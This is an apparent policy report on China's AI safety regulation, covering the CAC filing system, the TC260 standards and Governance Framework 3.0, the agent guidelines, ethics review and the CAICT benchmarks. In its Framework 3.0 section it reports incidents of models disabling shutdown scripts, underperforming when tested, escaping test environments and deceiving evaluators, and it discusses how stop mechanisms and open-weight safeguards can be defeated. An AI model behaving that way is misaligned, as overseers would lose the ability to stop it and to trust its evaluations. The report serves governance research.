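The first two groups, which contain 17 of the 31 risks, concern political and social content, and the standard treats them most strictly. A company needs at least 50 test questions for each of these 17 risks, compared with 20 for each of the others, and the keyword library and refusal tests have to cover only these 17. The list of 31 risks does not explicitly include weapons, cyberattacks or a model that acts on its own.

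An examiner could interpret some of the entries broadly. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as endangering national security or as content that other laws prohibit, and a chatbot that gave them would score lower. But the standard doesn't require any questions about nerve agents. A company could write all 50 of its national security questions about territorial disputes and insults to the flag and still comply.

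The pass marks are also too low for catastrophic risk. If a chatbot gives an unacceptable political answer to one question in ten, keyword filters can catch many of the bad answers, and the rest cause embarrassment. But a model that gave a workable recipe for a pathogen in one attempt out of ten would be dangerous regardless of its other nine answers.

The method is also limited because it consists of questions and answers. Bit Wise pointed out that the tests in the 2024 draft did not require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into misbehaving. Agents are even harder to test this way. Asking an agent about hacking reveals little about whether it can break into a network. To find out, testers would have to give it a practice network and some hours to work.

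The standard includes some ordinary computer security measures. Developers have to audit their code, look for hidden backdoors in the model and watch for malicious inputs. These measures help protect a model against attackers, such as someone trying to sabotage a hospital chatbot, but they do much less to protect people from an attacker who uses the model to target them.

TC260 had considered catastrophic risks before it drafted the standard, which grew out of a technical document it published in February 2024. In that document, it told developers to pay attention to long-term risks. According to Bit Wise, these included models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malicious software, or help make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 did not explain how to check for them. The draft national standard of May 2024 left the passage out, and the final risk list does not restore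 it. TC260 seems to have moved the subject to its AI Safety Governance Framework, which appeared four months after the draft and is only advisory.

### Models outside the filing system

The Interim Measures apply to services that offer generated content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. According to ChinaTalk's study of the registry, the main examples of what falls outside the Measures are AI that a company uses internally, non-public research such as military work, and operations overseas.

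The exemption suits a content regulator, because a model that the public never talks to can't spread rumours. It makes less sense for catastrophic risk. A laboratory could train a model far more capable than anything on the market and use it on its own code and experiments for a year without filing anything. If that model copied itself to an outside server, or an employee used it to plan an attack, the CAC might never have heard of the model. The developer faces its first official test only when it wants to launch a public product, and the dangerous period may have begun long before then.

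It is not always clear whether business products need a filing. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" fairly broadly and sometimes ask for filings on products only for enterprise customers. Still, the requirements are lighter for business software, and Bit Wise expected some companies to focus on it, or to launch abroad while they wait for approval at home.

GB/T 45654-2025 defines a service provider as anyone who supplies generative AI through an interactive interface, a programmable interface or similar means. A developer who uploads model weights to a public repository does not clearly meet this definition. If uploading does not count, the developer must file its own chatbot but can publish the weights without seeking permission, and the duty to file passes to whoever uses them to run a public service in China. Users abroad and people who run the model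 privately at home have no such duty.

In its February 2024 document, TC260 told providers who build on another company's foundation model to use one already on file with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still win approval for a service built on such a model if it retrained the model enough and showed that it complied. The drafters removed the clause from the national standard. Keeping it would have given developers of open models more reason to file, since Chinese companies could have built on filed models without trouble, but it would not have stopped anyone from publishing weights.

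The rules for phone-based AI show what controlling a local copy of a model would involve. The standard requires providers of on-device models to activate the service through official channels, update the keyword filters whenever the device goes online, and send out patches when they find a flaw. Providers can do this because they keep a connection to the phone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no such connection to its copies.

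The rules on updates leave a smaller gap. The standard requires a company to reassess its model after an "important" update, but the company does this in-house, and Bit Wise found little guidance on which updates count as important. The number of filed services is therefore a poor guide to how many versions of each model officials have examined. A developer might not think it needed to report an update that doubled its chatbot's ability to write attack code but left its political answers unchanged.

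### The wider mandate since January 2026

China has since broadened its legal language on AI safety in two documents that matter for the CAC. The first is a set of amendments to the Cybersecurity Law. The legislature's standing committee passed them in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Inside Privacy (2025), a law-firm blog, describes them as the first major update since the law's enactment, and the AI clause as the law's first explicit reference to artificial intelligence.

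That clause commits the state to support basic research and algorithms, to expand training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen ethical norms and safety oversight. Most of it is about promoting AI development. Inside Privacy found no implementation mechanism in it, and the clause gives no agency an oversight role. It helps the CAC indirectly, because the Cybersecurity Law already makes the CAC responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work, which gives it a good claim to write any detailed rules under the clause.

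The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan for an organisation and 1 million for an individual. They extended the law's reach abroad from attacks on critical infrastructure to any conduct that endangers China's network security. The new wording would cover an AI-enabled attack on Chinese networks from another country, but a Chinese developer that failed to test its own model for hacking ability would not obviously violate the law.

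On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the second document, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) considers it highly significant that regulators now treat agents as a separate subject rather than an extra layer on top of language models. The police and the science ministry signed the Interim Measures but not this document.

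A CAC official explained the document to reporters the same day. In Sinocism's translation, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the official said that agents' autonomy and high permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控). Chinese texts use the word *shikong* (失控) for AI that escapes human control.

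It probably means something milder here. The official had just discussed phone assistants and cloud-based agents, and an assistant that deletes the wrong files or spends its user's money is also out of control. Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the risks the guidelines cover as data poisoning, privacy breaches, algorithm manipulation and system failures, which supports the milder reading. Still, the wording is broad enough that a regulator could later apply it to an agent that resists being shut down.

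The official also wanted safety and control to cover an agent's whole life cycle, from research and development to deployment and marketing. The mention of research is new and potentially important, because the Interim Measures exempt research. But "opinions" are policy guidance, and under Chinese administrative law a document of this rank can't create penalties. A company whose agent proves unsafe in the laboratory has therefore acted against official guidance but can't be fined under the opinions alone. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) treats the document as preparation for later rules.

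The guidelines also have to support growth. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), they aim to carry out the AI Plus initiative. The CAC official cited one of the initiative's targets, more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. An agency that has to help meet such a target will find it awkward to restrict agents.

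### The CAC's expertise and incentives

Critics object to relying on the CAC because its officials specialise in content. Sheehan calls it a Party-centred organisation focused on content and ideology, and thinks its AI rules began mainly as a way to stop new technology from upsetting existing controls on what people read online. Its recent enforcement fits that description. In April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against AI-made disinformation, distorted versions of literary classics and low-grade "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Officials also checked whether models had completed their filings and safety reviews. In the first phase, they dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026).

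Those figures show that the CAC has long reach and plenty of staff time, but has spent that time on content. The drafting list of GB/T 45654-2025 gives some idea of whose knowledge it can draw on. The list names about 40 organisations, including CNCERT/CC (the national computer emergency response centre, which is under the CAC), a police research institute, several cybersecurity companies, and developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but no health agency or biosecurity institute. The CAC therefore has competent people close by for cyberattacks, but would have to bring in expertise on pathogens from elsewhere.

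Officials with a queue of applications also have a stronger incentive to check for politically offensive output than for dangerous capabilities. When a chatbot says something offensive about a Party leader, users share screenshots within the hour, and officials have to answer for the approval, which could end their careers. Approving a model that is unusually good at virology has no visible consequences, possibly for years.

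The CAC has already built the difficult part of a system for controlling frontier risks, which is the best reply to the critics. Every public chatbot needs its approval, it can test models without their filters, and companies are used to changing their products at its request. Article 17 requires a security assessment but does not specify its contents, so TC260 could add a group of risks covering weapons and cyberattacks to the standard. Provincial offices, which already ask for more than the standard does, could start testing for these risks sooner. Neither step needs a new law. Bit Wise similarly suggested in 2024 that a licensing system built for social control could become a formidable tool against frontier risks.

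There is some evidence that the approval system can cover new kinds of services. The CAC's latest batch of approvals includes three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. Companion services did get their own regulation, which Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI law treats as the newest part of the system, but it was a set of interim measures and did not need an act of the legislature. Sheehan sees the CAC's interests widening and recommends it to American officials as the best counterpart for talks on mandatory testing of frontier models.

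The CAC's workload need not rule out the idea. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. Only a small fraction of the 1,245 filed services can be near the frontier, so a demanding test for those few would be manageable. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised better standards for grading models and testing their safety. But in the same statement he promised to reduce companies' compliance costs, which a serious test for biological or cyber capabilities would raise.

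Pressure to approve models also comes from local governments. Many cities now make a successful filing a condition of local support for AI companies, ChinaTalk reports, so they have reason to count filings as achievements. The leadership has also taken work away from the CAC when it wanted growth. In 2023 it moved part of data policy to a new agency under the NDRC, the National Data Administration, whose task was to put data to economic use. That precedent may make CAC officials hesitate to hold up a national champion's best model over a danger that has never materialised. If they want political cover, they may have even more direct access to Cai Qi than it appears, since Sheehan says Cai chairs the cyberspace commission, though other accounts say Xi does.

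The filing system would still limit what new tests could do. An official with a test account can see how a model behaves as the company supplies it, but anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. To judge such a model properly, testers would need the weights before publication and would have to try removing the safeguards. New tests would not reach models that developers keep in-house, because Article 2 exempts them. Covering them would require an amended regulation or the national AI law that the NDRC says it is speeding up.

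## TC260 and the official definition of catastrophic AI risk

The AI Safety Governance Framework, written by the committee TC260, is the nearest thing China has to an official definition of catastrophic AI risk. It describes the dangers of weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. TC260 also wrote the tests that Chinese chatbots must pass, but those tests do not explicitly cover these dangers. The committee has issued a new edition of the Framework every September since 2024, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

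### Who writes the standards

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which oversees national standards, but on AI it works under the CAC's guidance. Although the CAC does not issue the Framework, it can shape the text because its own institutes help draft it. The CAC also presents each edition at its annual Cybersecurity Week and posts the text on its website. For version 3.0, TC260 brought together research institutes and companies, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the CAC's China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and its Data and Technology Support Centre as participants.

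Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as the CAC's preferred approach. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the agency did not rush to make more binding law, and it has kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Companies also take part. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei alongside laboratories, universities and technical institutes. TC260 needs the companies because they know the models best, but they also have an incentive to keep expensive tests out of any resulting standard.

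Until 2026, TC260 handled AI safety mainly in a special group for emerging technologies, which also had to deal with fields such as quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a separate AI Safety Working Group, WG9, whose leaders AI Safety in China identified:

| Post | Holder | Home institution | Its place in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory |
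| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT/CC | Under the CAC |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT | Under MIIT |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security | Under the police ministry |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Linked to the MSS by Western researchers |

The group has strong expertise in hacking, but none of the five institutions specialises in biology or public health. The group also works at a technical level. Its leaders can agree on how to test a model, but an expert from CAICT cannot commit the industry ministry to using the test.

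At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks. Zhou also suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. Testers in different countries would first have to agree on what makes a model dangerous, which could lead WG9 to develop more precise tests than the Framework contains.

### From framework to standard

A risk in the Framework has to pass through several stages before it affects a company:

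1. TC260 describes the risk in the Framework and pairs it with a countermeasure.
2. It decides which technical standards the countermeasure needs and adds them to a separate plan, the AI Safety Standards System.
3. It invites organisations to draft a particular standard, which a working group then revises until the authorities issue it.
4. A regulator uses the standard to approve or inspect products. Even a "recommended" standard is then hard to avoid, as developers found when the CAC tied GB/T 45654-2025 to filing.

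TC260 can move quickly through these stages. It published a draft of the Standards System in January 2025, four months after the first Framework. Sheehan and Singer report that by October, some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in effect. They expect China to turn its Framework into binding tools much faster than the United States has done with its similar, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

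Labelling is a favourable example, however. The CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI already required labels, so the standards might well have appeared without the Framework. They also cover content, where the CAC has the most experience and the strongest reason to act.

The standard on grading AI risks has moved more slowly. TC260 asked for organisations to help draft it ten days after releasing version 2.0 in September 2025. In April 2026 the subject was still on the committee's list of priorities for the year, which AI Safety in China gave as follows:

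- security classification and grading of AI applications
- assessment of how mature an organisation's AI security capabilities are
- security of services that imitate people
- safety of agents
- safety guardrails, the filters and controls that keep a system within limits
- data security and protection of personal information

The newsletter described these as WG9's most immediate drafting tasks. None is specifically about biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. The work on agents and guardrails could cover those subjects, and the grading standard could be used to decide which models deserve the most attention. But TC260 has not announced a standard that would require developers to test whether their models help people make a pathogen.

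WG9 also has to propose a system of AI safety standards. When the group began work, TC260 had not revised its January 2025 plan to match version 2.0, and according to the newsletter, a revision was likely to be among the first jobs. The revised plan will be informative because it has to turn general warnings into named standards. There is some precedent for including catastrophic risks, since Concordia AI noted frontier risks in Chinese technical standards plans in early 2025.

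If a standard soon covers loss of control, it will most likely be one on agents. In early 2026 an agent called OpenClaw spread so fast in China that several authorities issued warnings, and TC260 released a draft practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove it safely. Drafters were also working on a national standard for agent security. TC260 later published a 90-page study that divides the risks of agents into 11 threats. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the study deals mainly with near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Engineers would also need both measures to control a much more capable agent.

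### The three editions compared

TC260 has kept the same basic method throughout. It sorts risks into types, pairs them with technical countermeasures and adds recommendations on governance. The content has changed a good deal:

| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | TC260, with input from across the AI field | CNCERT/CC organised institutes and companies | TC260 organised CAC institutes, other researchers and companies |
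| Loss of control | An extreme future possibility | A principle of its own, with emergency stop mechanisms | Present-day incidents as well as future dangers |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical misuse | AI could help people reach weapons knowledge | A fuller warning, with advice to keep sensitive data out of training | Principles on preventing malicious use and seeking shared rules for catastrophic risk |
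| Open-weight models | Little direct treatment | Flaws spread, and criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Risk grading | The idea of grading systems, without a method | Three factors and five levels | The same three factors, with an appendix on grading |
| Emergency response | A passage on response | Circuit breakers and sharing of information on threats | A combined system of law, monitoring, warning and response |

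The framework's purpose has also shifted. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presented the document as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build agreement among governments, companies and others. Geopolitechs compares that version to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures covering research, deployment, operation and use.

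The Framework covered weapons from the start, and in 2025 TC260 explained more fully how AI could cause harm in this area. Models learn from broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some can also look up documents while answering. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the warning that extremists or terrorists could then "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons. TC260 calls this a loss of control over weapons knowledge, so "loss of control" in the Framework does not always refer to an AI system escaping its operators.

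One proposed countermeasure is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. That would make a model less useful to a terrorist, but according to the same passage, a model that can search for documents may recover what its developer left out. Someone would therefore have to test the finished system, including its search tools. For an open-weight model, they would also have to test whether further training on weapons data restores the knowledge.

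The section on AI escaping human control also grew in 2025. TC260 repeated its warning about AI that copies itself and seeks power. It added a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI, under which people make the final decision at critical stages. It suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote an expert commentary on the text, told Chinese readers that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

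### Loss of control in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems improve themselves and so speed up their own progress. It calls for monitoring whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control. The preface sets no threshold at which a developer should slow down or notify an official.

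The last of the document's five principles is to prevent loss of control. The committee singles out agents whose behaviour escapes control (行为失控) and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Most of this is Xi Jinping's language. The list closely follows the Politburo readout of April 2025, and the phrase about human control matches Xi's speech of July 2026. TC260 does not specify here who should build the system.

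The most concrete passage comes under the heading "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期), where TC260 warns that a model may break rules to finish a task. For example, it may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box on unexpected autonomous behaviour (非预期自主行为) describes three kinds of incident, which the drafters attribute to industry reports:

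- A model receives an order to shut down and carries on with its task by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- A model realises that it is in a test and deliberately performs worse, or conceals what it has done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model exploits a flaw in its test environment to raise its score, breaks out and enters real systems outside.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, as well as the validity of safety evaluations. It also weakens two of their own recommendations. A one-click stop offers little protection against a model that can rewrite the script that the button runs, and a developer assessing its own model could find no problems because the model recognised the test. Both measures would need support from outside the model, such as power or network controls it cannot reach, and testers who look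 for deliberate underperformance.

Version 3.0 also covers agents that launch cyberattacks without being asked. An agent with a legitimate task may decide that breaking into another system is the best way to complete it. TC260 says these attacks could, in severe cases, cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. It separately warns that people with little skill can now use ordinary language to order a complex attack, and that attackers might build and spread autonomous cyberweapons.

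TC260's classification puts unexpected behaviour among the risks inherent in a model, autonomous cyberattack among the risks of using AI, and escape from human control among the wider consequences for society. Separating the dangers this way helps engineers find the right countermeasure, but a regulator who read only the part relevant to one product could miss how they connect. The classification also covers hallucinations, inaccurate personal information and foreign export controls on chips. The principles use the term "catastrophic risk" (灾难性风险) only in calling for research on shared rules for dealing with it. They do not define the term, for instance by a number of deaths or a level of economic damage.

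### Open models, grading and agents

Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They found its recommendations unsatisfying because TC260 mainly called for more assessment of how flaws spread from such models. In version 3.0, the committee states the central difficulty more directly: users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and nobody can repair all the copies at once.

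It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to inspect the safety rules their makers design. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them for defence. Both points are fair, but developers still can't easily recall a model once they have published it.

In an interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interviewer said the new edition sets prohibitions and "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models. By this description, the prohibitions apply to people who obtain and use a model and would do less to restrict developers who publish one.

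The grading method may eventually matter more than the descriptions of risk, because regulators can use it to decide where to focus. In version 2.0, TC260 proposed five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the three factors that determine the level: where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps these factors in its principles, and its Chinese text includes a three-page appendix on grading.

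These factors suit an AI system in a hospital or a power station better than a frontier model inside a laboratory, which may have only a few hundred users and no public application. Such a model could score low on two factors while being more capable than anything on the market. A good grading standard would place a model in the top level for extreme capability alone. If the drafters average the three factors instead, they could give their lowest grades to some of the models that most need testing.

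Agents get the longest appendix, a nine-page framework for managing their risks. In the main text, TC260 sorts those risks into four groups:

| Part of the agent | Example of what goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its credentials. |
| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands its instructions, or an attacker changes its goal. |
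| Use of tools | A hostile or corrupted tool feeds it false information. |
| Memory | Somebody plants false information that affects its later decisions. |

A company can act on all four today by limiting permissions, checking tools and keeping records. These precautions would also make it harder for a more dangerous agent to access outside systems. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that agents had caused a structural shift in governance because their online actions now have physical effects.

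### Who has to act

Version 3.0 has a chapter on governance measures that covers top-level design, the capacity to govern, regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings in which companies can try out new technology), management and public consensus. "Top-level design" (顶层设计) is the usual Chinese term for planning by the central leadership, so a reader would look in that section, which is about a page long, for a division of labour among ministries.

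CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio account, reports that the new edition clarifies everyone's responsibilities. "Government departments" (政府部门) focus on improving rules and standards and strengthening monitoring and evaluation. Companies carry the main responsibility and must build safety into each stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. Industry associations regulate their members, and the public provides oversight. The account does not name a department for any of the government's tasks.

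In the principles, TC260 also wants clear safety duties for those who develop models, provide services and use systems, and prompt measures against risks to national security and human survival, but it doesn't name a ministry or regulator that has to take those measures. The only organisation it names for a task is the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that it hopes will serve as a platform for cooperation.

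AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies version 1.0 as applying mainly to the private sector and not to the government. In version 2.0, TC260 asked sector regulators to adapt its grading system to their own fields. A banking or transport regulator can do that for the products it supervises, but the request doesn't specify who grades a general-purpose model that belongs to no sector.

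TC260 is a standards committee and has no authority to assign duties to the police or the health ministry. But it could easily have named an existing body in the Framework, so the fact that it named none is modest evidence that no such body had a settled public role in September 2026.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, an official close to the drafting, told reporters how he would like oversight to work. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review and spot-check them, with testing continuing as the technology changed. This is a sensible design for frontier models as well, provided outside testers can examine a model before release and the regulator can act on what they find. Li did not identify the regulator in CNR's report.

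### The Framework's influence on binding rules

The best argument for taking the Framework seriously comes from Wen Yuheng, who told state television that it is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick (标尺) when they supervise a company. A developer that follows it also gains customers' trust. Using the Framework as a yardstick fits the CAC's existing practice, since provincial offices often ask for more than the written standard. An official worried about an AI agent's permissions could point to the relevant passage and ask the company to explain itself, without waiting for a new regulation.

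The document also seems to be meant for readers inside China, although its official English translations, published for every edition, could suggest a mainly diplomatic purpose. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was primarily domestic. The CAC had released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting at which China promoted a different AI initiative, and the first edition had already led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 came out at the same event.

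The evidence on catastrophic risk is much weaker. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI after the Framework's first edition appeared, left open how far the Framework's frontier risks would enter final standards. Disappointingly, TC260 left the Framework's warnings about weapons and uncontrollable AI out of the final chatbot standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The CAC probably wanted a filing standard for the content problems it already knew how to check.

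Some of the influence also runs from government policy to the Framework. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT used the phrase "behavioural loss of control" in their joint policy on agents, four months before TC260 put it in the principles of version 3.0. Overlaps like this are hard to interpret because the CAC is involved in both kinds of document. But they suggest that the Framework partly records what officials have already agreed on, in which case it may have had very little influence on later regulations that resemble it.

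The leadership's preferences also limit what TC260 can do. TC260 opens its principles by describing innovation and development as the first priority (第一要务). In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker cited version 2.0 as a sign that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda, but thought the government was still undecided about it. During such a period, a committee will find it harder to impose a test that could delay a leading Chinese model than to write about extinction.

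So far, the Framework has been a better guide to what TC260 will study than to what developers must do about catastrophic risk. That could change quickly if the CAC added dangerous capabilities to the filing standard, or if the grading standard put the strongest models in a class that requires outside testing. Either step would depend on tests that officials trust. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped draft version 3.0, told reporters that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. These are ordinary security checks, and they are easier to design than a test of whether a model is hiding its capabilities.

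## The industry ministry and its testing institutes

Many of the engineers who could design tests for dangerous AI models work for MIIT, the industry ministry. The ministry regulates telecoms, promotes manufacturing and software, and runs research institutes that test products. Sheehan calls its role in AI policy "tech support", because it signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. Since April 2026 it has also led an ethics review system that covers AI research, which is exempt from the CAC's filing rules.

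### The ministry's powers

MIIT signed both the 2023 measures on generative AI and the 2026 policy on agents. That gave it a say in the drafting, but the CAC runs the filing system. On its own authority, MIIT licenses telecoms and internet businesses, and it has ordered app stores to remove apps that misuse personal data. It could presumably act the same way against a company whose chatbot had caused a disaster. However, these licences concern the business that offers a service, and a company can get one without showing that its model is unable to help with a cyberattack.

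MIIT also sets industry standards. In December 2024 it created a technical committee for AI with a working group on safety and governance, according to Concordia AI. The committee's draft plan, published in March 2025, allows two to three years to complete the standards. Several of the planned standards relate to frontier risks, including those on risk classification, agent safety and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers).

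### Ethics review of AI research

Ten government departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review in April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates them in full. The science ministry had led the early push for such reviews, Sheehan writes, but MIIT took the lead on the AI rules. The science ministry still coordinates research ethics across all fields. A project goes through these steps:

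1. The project leader applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if it has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithm, data, test methods and expected uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. At least five committee members meet to consider it. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it.
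3. If the project belongs to one of three listed types, a provincial authority or central ministry assembles outside experts to check the committee's opinion, which takes up to another 30 days.
4. The committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year, or every six months for the listed types. It can suspend or end a project whose risks have changed.

Committee members must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Under controllability, they ask whether users can guide the system and intervene in its operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. A committee could use those questions to delay work on an agent that resists being shut down, even if the laboratory never meant to release it. Of China's published procedures, this one offers the best opportunity to address loss of control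 during development.

But the committee belongs to the organisation whose project it judges. The measures require the organisation to protect the committee's independence, which may be hard when the project is a company's next flagship model. Geopolitechs compares the system to the continuing oversight of medicines and medical research. The comparison fits the repeated reviews better than the initial approval, because a drug company cannot approve its own drug.

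Outside experts therefore matter a great deal, and the list determines which projects they review. It covers systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can sway public opinion or mobilise society; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. It does not mention biological weapons or hacking. An official could argue that every frontier model belongs on the list because any powerful language model can sway public opinion, but the experts reviewing it might well be specialists in public opinion.

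Article 26 weakens the check further. If a project already needs a filing or licence that includes ethical requirements, the outside review may not be needed. That exemption could apply to most public chatbots, and the CAC's filing tests do not explicitly cover catastrophic capabilities. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT's science and technology department presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

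The measures set no penalties of their own and refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. A laboratory that ignored its committee's doubts about an autonomous agent might not have broken any of these laws. In May 2026, MIIT started an AI ethics review pilot in provinces that host national zones for AI industrial innovation. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the problems that prompted it. Committees that train on these harms will get little practice in judging a model's ability to design a pathogen.

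### Three institutes under the ministry

CAICT, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) are public institutions under MIIT. They belong to the state but are not government departments. Such institutes usually get their money from the state budget and from fees for testing, certification and research. The fees can create a conflict of interest when the developer being tested pays them.

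CAICT does the most visible safety work of the three. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS, recommended CAICT as a counterpart for foreign institutes that wanted to discuss evaluations. CAICT's test platform, Fangsheng, checks a model's answers for problems such as gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". A CAICT report on the platform prominently cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over from humanity.

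One benchmark on Fangsheng is slightly relevant to that fear. It apparently checks whether a model produces appeals for its own rights, which is a poor measure of loss of control. A developer can train a model never to mention its rights without changing what it does when someone tries to switch it off. The benchmark is also likely to flag harmless chatbots, which may have picked up speeches about robot freedom from science fiction.

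CAICT has written about severe risks more than it has publicly tested for them. IAPS found that CAICT's paper on governing large models discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) gives companies a framework for organising their risk work, then identifying, assessing and responding to particular risks. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) says that safety evaluation is becoming harder and that traditional management does not fit AI well. Both reports are mainly guides for industry, so each company decides how much risk to accept.

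CESI, a standards institute under MIIT, also matters to the CAC's system because it hosts the secretariat of TC260. It is the first listed drafter of *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a TC260 draft guide to using AI applications safely. Two other MIIT institutes worked on the guide, as did technical centres of the CAC and of the health and emergency ministries.

A CESI researcher commented on the first edition of the Framework and, according to Concordia AI, stressed the need for standards to implement it, such as safety requirements for generative AI services. CESI is well suited to writing such standards. If officials settled on a sound test for biological or cyber capabilities, CESI would know how to turn it into a document that hundreds of companies could follow. It has no public programme for running such tests itself.

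CCID is mainly a think tank on industrial policy, though it also has a software testing centre and a consulting business that listed in Hong Kong in 2002. Both CCID and CAICT are founding members of CnAISDA. CCID's strengths are market research and advising the ministry, and there is little public evidence that it measures catastrophic risk.

### CAICT's benchmark and the new one of July 2026

CAICT also runs a series called AI Safety Benchmark, in which it puts many models through the same test. The round for the third quarter of 2026 dealt with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. CAICT tested whether models kept to the facts, to their own judgement and to proper principles. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) gives the results for 26 models:

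| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rate of sycophantic answers | 9.4 per cent |
| Highest rate | 25.5 per cent |
| Models above 15 per cent | 6 |
| Models above 10 per cent, including those six | 14 |
| Models below 5 per cent | 11 |

The models fall into two groups, with only one model between 5 and 10 per cent. Models from eleven developers, or at least eleven model versions, had low rates, so the others could probably improve. Sycophancy can also seriously harm a user with delusions, but it has much less to do with mass harm, and a model with a perfect score could still be very good at hacking.

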